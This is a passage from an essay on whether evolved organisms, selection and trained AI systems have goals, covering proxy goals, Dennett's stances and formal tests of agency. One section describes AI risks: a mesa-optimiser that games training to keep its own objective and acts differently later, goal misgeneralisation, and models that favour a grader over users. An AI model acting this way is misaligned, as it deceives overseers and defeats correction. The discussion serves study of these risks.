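Selection can favour such a proxy goal even when a more accurate one is available. Suppose an animal gains ten points by eating nourishing food and loses one by eating something useless. One type of animal eats everything sweet. Another detects nourishment directly and never makes a mistake, but its extra senses use up 0.2 points for each food it examines.

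| Share of sweet foods that nourish | Animal that eats anything sweet | Animal that detects nourishment |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.45 | 9.30 |
| 80% | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| 40% | 3.40 | 3.80 |

Selection favours a sweet tooth as long as more than 80% of sweet foods are nourishing. The more accurate goal spreads only if that share falls below 80% and some animals already have the goal.

A stand-in can be inaccurate even in the environment where it evolved, if one kind of mistake does more harm than another. Jablonka and Ginsburg discuss what Randolph Nesse called the smoke detector principle, that animals overreact to signs of danger because a false alarm does little harm. If fleeing for nothing does one unit of harm and ignoring a real predator does 100, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. At that threshold, about 99 out of every 100 escapes are unnecessary.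 Such an animal is not trying to have accurate beliefs about predators, and its fear will often seem excessive to an observer.

Fitness is also a poor candidate for an inner goal because an animal can't perceive it. Fitness depends on how many offspring the animal can expect to have, which can't be known in time to guide what it eats today. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, founders of evolutionary psychology, therefore described people as "adaptation executers" rather than fitness maximisers. People have the appetites, fears and attachments that helped their ancestors reproduce, and they act on these whether or not doing so still leads to more children. Contraception, for example, lets people satisfy sexual desire, which evolved because it led to reproduction, without having children.

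People still have real goals, though "leave as many descendants as possible" is rarely one of them. Some of the adaptations they execute are goal-seeking ones, and a person who plans a week ahead for a good meal clearly represents that meal. Similarly, Okasha notes that biologists explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the rats don't want to waste resources. This explanation describes the advantage of the behaviour, and the rats need not think about resources at all.

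### An internal estimate of fitness

The biologist J. H. van Hateren thinks that organisms contain an estimate of their own fitness. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (2013), he accepts that ordinary evolution produces only apparent goals. He then adds one feature, that organisms alter their own mutation rate according to how well they are doing. Many cells do mutate more under stress, for example when they lack nutrients.

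A hypothetical case in his paper shows how this can steer a lineage. Suppose one type in four has a low mutation rate (0.5), the others have a high one (3.5), and all types are equally fit. Lineages leave the low-rate types more slowly than the others, so most of the population eventually belongs to the low-rate types. The organisms' own rule therefore affects where the population ends up, even though each mutation is random.

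That rule wouldn't last, because it would use up organisms' resources without benefiting them. Selection would instead favour a rule that lowers the mutation rate when fitness is high, since it keeps good types and moves away from bad ones. In van Hateren's simulations, populations that followed such a rule gradually drove competing populations with fixed mutation rates to extinction.

Van Hateren calls an organism's actual expected rate of reproduction its true fitness, and the internal signal that estimates this rate its estimated fitness. An exact estimate would require the organism to simulate itself, its rivals and its surroundings, so organisms have to use rules of thumb about things such as nutrition and danger. Selection favours improving the estimate only while the benefit outweighs the resources required. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015) applies the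 idea to behaviour as well. An animal automatically does whatever has reliably worked, and varies its behaviour when its estimated fitness is low and it can't foresee what would help.

A calorie-free sweet drink raises an organism's estimate of its fitness without changing its true fitness. The two usually stay close because organisms whose estimates were badly wrong left fewer descendants.

It is less clear that the estimate gives an organism what van Hateren calls a genuine goal. The signal reflects how well the organism is doing, but doesn't represent any particular end. He says the estimate is probably spread throughout an organism's physiology and not stored as a single quantity. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because hunger, pain and stress could all affect behaviour without forming an estimate of anything. His simulations don't settle this, since he gave the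 simulated organisms an estimate that could be as accurate as they needed.

### Unity of purpose

If an organism's signals together amount to a goal, its traits should mostly serve the same end. This is Okasha's condition of unity of purpose. He bases it on how we understand people, whose goals must fit together reasonably well and whose actions must tend to further those goals.

Some flowering plants violate the condition because of genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. A plant generally passes on its mitochondria through its seeds but not its pollen. Suppose an ordinary plant produces ten seeds and fathers ten more on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation then stops it from making pollen, which frees enough resources for one more seed. The mitochondrial genes now reach 11 offspring instead of ten, so the mutation spreads. But a typical gene in the cell's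 nucleus reaches half the offspring of both kinds, so its total falls from ten to five and a half.

Wilson reports Okasha's view that in such cases we can treat male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, but not of the plant. Okasha gives a similar example in flies. Some males carry an X chromosome whose genes disrupt the production of sperm with a Y chromosome. Such a fly produces far fewer sperm, but all of them carry the X. Most of the fly's other traits still help it to reproduce.

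Wilson replies that we could just as well say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria. Since he thinks that unity comes in degrees, he doesn't accept that such a conflict forces us to switch from describing the organism to describing its genes. Red fire ants show how hard it is to find a case that does. Workers with one version of a gene decapitate queens with another, apparently recognising them by smell. A biologist could say either that the gene is eliminating its rival or that the ant is attacking queens that smell wrong.

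Wilson is right that a little conflict doesn't stop an organism from being an agent. But saying that a plant "tolerates" its sterility doesn't help us predict that sterility, whereas knowing that its nuclear and mitochondrial genes are inherited by different routes does. Whether an organism counts as a single agent seems to depend on which trait we are explaining. We can treat a male-sterile plant as one when we ask why its roots grow towards water, because its nuclear and mitochondrial genes benefit alike, but not when we ask why it has no pollen.

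Stand-ins such as hunger and fear can conflict even if both evolved because they helped the whole animal. A hungry animal may be afraid of the only place where there is food, but it can still act as one agent by weighing its hunger against its fear. An ant that climbs a blade of grass for the benefit of a parasitic fluke has a deeper conflict, because no weighing of its own needs would lead it there.

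### Goals in trained AI systems

Researchers ask the same question about AI systems, because training also keeps whatever scores well without specifying how the system should work internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that evolution had produced humans, who search for ways to achieve ends other than reproductive success. They argued that training might likewise produce a system that searches among possible actions for ones that score well on an objective of its own. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

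Their reasons for expecting this resemble the case for represented goals in animals. If a system faces many kinds of task, a general method of search can cover situations that a list of responses would miss. A search procedure can also be simpler than the list it replaces. But training tests only the system's behaviour, so a mesa-objective that merely correlates with the score can pass every test. They also described a possibility with no parallel in plankton, in which a system that understood it was in training might score well on purpose, so that training would not change its objective, and behave differently later.

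In 2019 this was a theoretical argument, without a clear example of a trained mesa-optimiser. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated part of the argument in a simple video game. They trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the far right end of a level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the end. It was following something that had accompanied the reward in training, as the plankton follow light. The experiment doesn't show that the system represented the end of the level as a goal, since a habit of running to the right would look much the same.

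In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reward need not have reward as a goal, as many people had assumed it would. In most such training, the reward is a number that the training program uses, after the system acts, to strengthen the computations that led to the action. If a system reached a coin because it was attending to coins, training strengthens its attention to coins. The system's goal need not include the number, just as the simple rule for the pecking pigeon contained no term for a future reward.

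Training can produce a system that seeks reward only if the system first sometimes acts on thoughts about reward, so that training has something to strengthen. Turner argued that this needs its own explanation, not that it could never happen. Similarly, we can't assume that an animal wants descendants just because selection favoured having them.

Language models make that first step more likely because they can reason about how someone will grade them. Such reasoning can succeed in many tasks, so more varied training may favour it. Højmark and colleagues tested whether training has this effect in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

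A grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model that aims to please the grader usually behaves the same as one that aims to please the user. To separate the two aims, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

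This is stronger evidence than a high score would be, because it shows which of two usually linked goals the model follows when they conflict. It also fits Turner's argument better than it might seem to, because if reward were automatically the goal of any system trained on it, we would not expect the preference to grow during the run. But the result does count against assuming that a model trained by reward will remain indifferent to the reward's source.

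The experiment does not show whether a late version of the model pursues the grader's approval as an end or has a strong habit of doing whatever it believes graders favour. Researchers could test this by adapting Dickinson's test for rats, in which experimenters make a rat's food unattractive. They could teach the model that the grader's verdict no longer has any effect, then see whether it still sides with the grader.

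## Whether the selecting process should be called an agent

Selection can produce agents, and Daniel Dennett argued that we can fully understand selection itself only by describing it as an agent. He claimed that using the language of reasons and choices lets us see patterns in evolution that we would otherwise miss, though he didn't think evolution has a mind.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's materials. From the design stance, we assume that it has a function and performs it well. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

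*Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) gives examples that show what each stance adds. An archaeologist who finds a hammer head can infer the shape of one end of the missing handle from the hole, but only by assuming that the two parts once formed a working tool. We can predict that a driver will stop for an obstacle in the road because he wants to avoid a crash, without knowing anything about his brain cells. Chemistry predicts an oxygen atom's behaviour about as easily without saying that the atom "wants" to complete its electron shell. For Dennett, the intentional stance is justified when it makes prediction much easier than the other stances do.

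He applied it to the broken-wing display of ground-nesting birds, and wrote out the reasoning that would justify the trick. An approaching predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. The predator would chase the parent if it expected to catch the bird, and it would expect to if the parent seemed unable to fly. Even if Ristau is right that the piping plover wants to lead intruders away, the plover need not have followed this argument about a predator's beliefs. Yet the display evolved because it deceives predators, so the argument helps explain the behaviour even of a bird that never reasoned through it.

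Dennett called such an argument a free-floating rationale. He asked who had recognised it and answered Mother Nature, "That is to say: nobody." He accepted that selection has no foresight and represents neither its choices nor its reasons, but stressed that it can favour a design for one reason and not another. This is close to Sober's point that hearts were selected for pumping blood and not for thumping. The point seems correct, but it is less clear that we need to call selection an agent to express it.

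### Mother Nature's beliefs

To test Dennett's proposal, von Bülow tries to work out what Mother Nature believes and wants. She wants the members of a population to reproduce better than their rivals. She believes that good eyesight helps most animals to survive, but that in a dark cave the resources are better used for something else. Our only evidence that she holds these beliefs is which animals leave more offspring.

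We need beliefs to explain what people do largely because people can be wrong. A driver who wants to stop may press the clutch, mistaking it for the brake. Mother Nature would make a similar mistake if she favoured poor eyesight where good eyesight was more useful. This could happen if lightning kept striking the animals with the best eyes, but von Bülow argues that such bad luck is almost impossible among large numbers of animals over many generations. Mother Nature's settled beliefs would therefore always be true, so we can leave them out and simply say that good eyesight spread because it helped animals to reproduce.

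In small populations, luck matters more than this suggests. Suppose one member of an asexual population of ten has a mutation that lowers its fitness by 1%. In standard models, its descendants eventually take over more than 9% of the time, compared with 10% for a harmless mutation. In a population of 1,000, they take over less than one time in a million. Still, a small population's bad luck is not much like a false belief, because it doesn't help us predict whether the next harmful mutation will spread. A driver who mistakes the clutch for the brake will probably press it again at the next obstacle, so his belief does help us predict what he will do.

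The design stance doesn't suit selection either, according to von Bülow. Unlike with a hammer, we can't infer one part of the process from another. If regularly producing an effect were enough to give something a function, everything would have one. A single goal for the whole of evolution would also have to explain why selection improves both a predator's ability to hunt and its prey's ability to escape.

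Dennett had another reason for treating natural selection as an agent, which was that he thought our ability to think about things derives from it. He described selection as having an unthinking version of the same ability. But something that produces agents need not be an agent itself. If it had to be, as von Bülow points out, we would need another agent to explain natural selection.

His alternative is the selection stance. We treat a process as one that keeps sorting things by some quality and by anything that promotes it, and we assume it makes progress in the long run. Selection then favours a bird's pretending to have a broken wing because this lures predators away, which saves chicks and so increases reproduction. Nobody has to understand these connections. We may still need the intentional stance to see why a predator would chase an injured bird, but we apply it to the predator and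 not to selection.

The assumption of progress doesn't always hold. When defectors spread through a population of cooperators, selection favours the higher payoff in every generation, yet the average payoff falls. We can use the selection stance to predict which variant will spread, but not to conclude that the population will be better off. Although von Bülow calls his arguments persuasive at best, the one about beliefs is hard to answer. A defender of Dennett would need to find a prediction about selection that depends on what Mother Nature believes, and not only on which traits help.

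### Does talk of agents mislead biologists?

Describing evolution in terms of agents is unnecessary, and Godfrey-Smith argued in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that it is often harmful too. He accepted that thinking of evolution as a contest between agents can be useful, but called it "something of a trap" because it is hard to stop. People are good at thinking about rivals and their plans, so they find an explanation that includes an agenda more satisfying than a list of causes. He used Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing a strategy behind every evolutionary outcome.

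Psychology gives some support to this worry. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) cites a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and the adults attributed goals and intentions to the shapes. But a habit of seeing agents doesn't prove that biologists reach false conclusions, and Dennett complained in 2011 that Godfrey-Smith had given no shocking or embarrassing examples.

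Veit tries to supply some. One involves *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the mat-forming bacterium that Barnett and colleagues used. Mutants that don't help hold the mat together still benefit from it, but as they multiply, the mat falls apart. Biologists called these mutants "cheats". In 2010 Paul Rainey and a colleague suggested that cheats could also help the group, because they can leave a doomed mat and start a new one. Hammerschmidt and colleagues later found that groups became fitter when their life cycle included cheats than when the experimenters removed them. Veit thinks the idea looks obvious in hindsight and that calling the mutants "cheats" helped hide it.

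Another of Veit's examples is the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When its cells starve, they gather into a structure in which only some survive, as spores. One strain couldn't make viable spores unless it joined cells of another strain, so biologists called it a cheater too. In the laboratory it first caused cooperation to collapse, then mutated into a strain that survived starvation without help and dominated its rivals. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends calling such strains "producers" and "non-producers", so that the names don't suggest one kind can only do harm.

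These cases show that a loaded word can draw attention away from a hypothesis, but they do not show that such a word delayed anyone. Rainey and his colleague used "cheats" in the title of the paper that proposed the new idea. The supposed agents here are bacteria, so the cases bear on Okasha's type 1 thinking and not on whether selection itself is an agent.

*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) gives better examples. Biologists used to think that worker bees served their queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards explained some behaviour as being for the good of the group. His critics replied that he had ignored selection among individuals. If an animal limits its own breeding to avoid exhausting the group's food, a neighbour that doesn't will usually leave more descendants.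 In both cases, biologists assigned a goal to the wrong thing and reached a false or poorly supported conclusion.

Godfrey-Smith also has an objection that doesn't depend on such cases. An agent can pursue a goal over thousands of generations only if it lasts that long, at least in the form of copies. Genes last in this way, so describing evolution in terms of agents encourages biologists to treat genes as central. But selection doesn't require anything to last so long. The Price equation, for example, applies even if every offspring differs from its parent.

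### Agency in organisms

Some biologists treat agency as a real property of all organisms. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) argues that we plainly experience living things as active in their own right, and that biologists came to overlook this as mechanistic thinking spread from the 17th century on. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, call this kind of agency an empty concept and reject the claim that organisms have a capacity for pursuing goals that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

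DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of a healing wound. If we say that it heals because the organism has the goal of healing, we can't predict when healing will fail. Studying the chemical signals that control healing can help us predict this. Another example is *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they become anaemic and die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. To find out whether the frenzy is adaptive, we have to compare how many offspring males have with and without it, and selection then explains the behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that people and perhaps some other animals have mental goals, but they think there is no further kind of goal-directedness that yeast, ferns and mammals all share.

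In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that the paper he was answering had "tilted at a broad target", though he agreed that bold claims about biological agency would need strong proof. His complaint has some force, because a biologist can call a bacterium an agent and still accept that mechanisms and selection explain everything it does. The argument against calling selection itself an agent is stronger. If selection explains why organisms seem to have goals, giving selection its own goal would leave another goal to explain.

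Bourrat and Barron separate two questions, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. The first is whether a system can maintain itself. As a test, they suggest imagining it moved to a random place in its normal environment. A honeybee colony would usually carry on in a new field, but a heart would fail unless a surgeon reconnected it. A gene moved to a random place in a cell's nucleus would generally fail too. Some stretches of DNA called retrotransposons pass, because they carry instructions for the proteins that copy them into new places in the genome. Passing makes a system a candidate for having a goal but doesn't prove that it has one.

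The second question is whether mentioning a goal makes an explanation more useful. The two answers can differ:

| | Explanation without a goal | Explanation with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Can't maintain itself | The steps of a biochemical pathway | The heart is for pumping blood |
| Can maintain itself | How a bacterium controls its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to eat |

Bourrat and Barron discuss organised biological systems, not selection, but we can ask their questions about the field of downy plants. The plants could survive in another field, but the beetles there would determine whether thick down continued to spread. Selection is a pattern of births and deaths, with no organisation of its own to maintain, so it fails the first test. Attributing a goal to selection may still be useful in an explanation. If we imagine that selection is trying to keep beetles out, we might guess that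 tougher skin will spread too, and then check.

### A causal test of agency

AI researchers have tried to define agents precisely enough to test for them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

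The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Because of ice, the mouse moves in the direction it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, choosing left would give it the same 70% chance. A mouse that could learn about the change would switch to the left. The test also checks why the mouse switches. If its choice stopped affecting where it ended up, further changes to the ice should no longer affect its choice.

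The answer can depend on whether we include the process that made the system. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat fails the test, but the thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, an AI system that has finished learning from reward generally fails, while the training process passes.

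Suppose we treat the environment in the beetles' field as the possible agent. Its action is to destroy more thin-downed fruit than thick-downed fruit, and the effect is that thick down spreads. If a gardener sowed enough extra seeds of whichever variety the beetles damaged most, thin down would spread instead, but the beetles would still attack thin-downed fruit because it is easier to eat. The environment fails the test because it doesn't change its behaviour to help thick down. A pigeon fancier who wants short beaks would pass, because he would breed from different birds if his short-beaked ones began to produce long-beaked chicks.

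As thin down spread, the beetles would have more food, so they might multiply and attack more fruit. The environment would then be responding to the effects of its own actions. But the gardener would respond to the extra damage by sowing still more thin-downed plants, so the change would not help thick down. Kenton and colleagues warn that their method can mistakenly identify something as an agent unless further assumptions hold, including that agents always choose the best response available. A beetle may itself be an agent, but its goal would be food, not thick down.

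The population passes the test over many generations, although each plant fails it. The population's action is to grow a certain mix of down, and the effect is the number of offspring each variety leaves. If a new pest attacked thick-downed fruit instead, each living plant would keep the down it had, but thin down would spread over the generations, as long as some plants still had it. If down made no difference to the number of offspring, a change of pest would no longer shift the mix except by luck. Similarly, AI training passes the test although the finished system fails it.

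The test gives little reason to call the population an agent, because three savings accounts pass it in the same way. If the bank swaps their interest rates, the shares of the total held in each account start shifting in the other direction. If all the accounts pay the same interest, the shares stay the same. The test shows that a population responds to consequences, which we already knew from the replicator equation, but not that the population has any more of a goal than the accounts do.

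### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or no, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use Dennett's intentional stance to measure how goal-directed a system is. They measure how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Because an agent may be bad at reaching its goal, they consider every possible level of success. For each level, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. They then use the prediction that best fits the system's actual behaviour.

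Suppose a mouse moves towards some cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best prediction gives those same probabilities. Using natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a simple change would make the score negative for the mouse that runs away. A system always scores zero for a goal that its choices can't affect.

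Suppose a beetle finds a thin-downed fruit beside a thick-downed one and attacks the thin-downed one 80% of the time. The beetle scores 0.19 for the goal of getting an easy meal and 0.19 for the goal of spreading thick down, because the same choice serves both. The causal test separates these goals by changing what the choice leads to, but the measure only shows that both fit the beetle's behaviour.

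We can also calculate a score for the plants. For a single choice, the measure predicts that a system will pick each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is how far the option serves the goal and β is how reliably the system pursues it. If U is the logarithm of a variety's fitness, w, this becomes w^β. Varieties that start equally common have shares proportional to wᵗ after t generations, so the prediction fits perfectly when β equals t. The score then equals the information that the population has gathered by Krakauer's formula, calculated with natural logarithms instead of in bits. It rises as thick down takes over, so by this measure the population becomes more goal-directed simply because time passes, and the savings accounts would get the same scores.

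### Who chooses the goal and the boundary?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be after that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Somebody has to choose which of these to test, and we can always make a goal more specific. The same difficulty arose with Fodor's frog.

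Some of their technical objections are weaker. They object that if there is no cheese, every behaviour scores zero for the goal of getting it, which makes zero the highest possible score. But zero seems right when nothing the mouse does can get it any cheese. They raise a more serious difficulty with two mice, each of which bases its choice on what it expects the other to do. The simple version of the measure can't represent this, and in the methods that can, the amount of calculation grows exponentially. Selection often involves the same kind of dependence. An orange-throated lizard's fitness depends on the colours of the other lizards, so we would have to choose a mix of colours before calculating a score.

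They also looked for goals inside AI systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its internal settings. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't store goals in a directly readable form. But the experiment shows only that the programs they tried couldn't identify the task from these settings, and they acknowledge that the programs' own limitations might be responsible.

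Their main argument still seems right, because every score depends on a choice of goal and options. But once someone has made that choice, the score depends on what the system does. A mouse that moves at random scores zero for reaching the cheese, no matter who calculates the score.

We also have to decide where a system begins and ends, and Samengo argues that this determines whether we see an agent. When Maxwell's demon lets gas molecules through a door in one direction only, they all end up in one chamber. If we count only the gas as the system, it seems to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon's memory, which stores where each molecule came from, the entropy stays the same and the apparent goal disappears. An observer who ignored the demon would also make bad predictions if the demon sometimes stopped working.

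Samengo goes further and says that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. This criterion is too broad, because a pond's entropy falls when it freezes, and we gain nothing by saying that freezing is the pond's goal. But the point about boundaries applies to the causal test too. A single downy plant fails the test, many generations of plants pass it, and the beetles fail it if the supposed goal is thick down. These results don't conflict, since each is about a different system.

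### Facts and words

Dennett and von Bülow agree that the broken-wing display spread because it saved chicks, and that nobody planned it. They disagree about which vocabulary we need to describe this. Their dispute would become factual if the intentional stance let us predict something about selection that the selection stance did not.

Whether talk of agents misleads biologists is a factual question. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of students the same results, calling the mutants "cheats" for one group and "non-producers" for the other, and comparing the hypotheses each group suggests. The claim that organisms have a capacity that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain is also factual, but its supporters need to say what observation would reveal that capacity.

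People can agree on every fact about the downy plants and still disagree about whether to call the population an "agent". The mix of plants changes when the effects of down change, but no plant or beetle acts for the sake of the mix, and nothing represents thick down as a goal. The population is therefore an agent if the word covers anything that adapts to the consequences of its behaviour, but not if an agent must represent its goals.

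Calling the population an agent can still affect what people expect. They might expect it to keep a few plants with thin down in case the beetles leave, but nothing in the replicator equation would lead it to do so.
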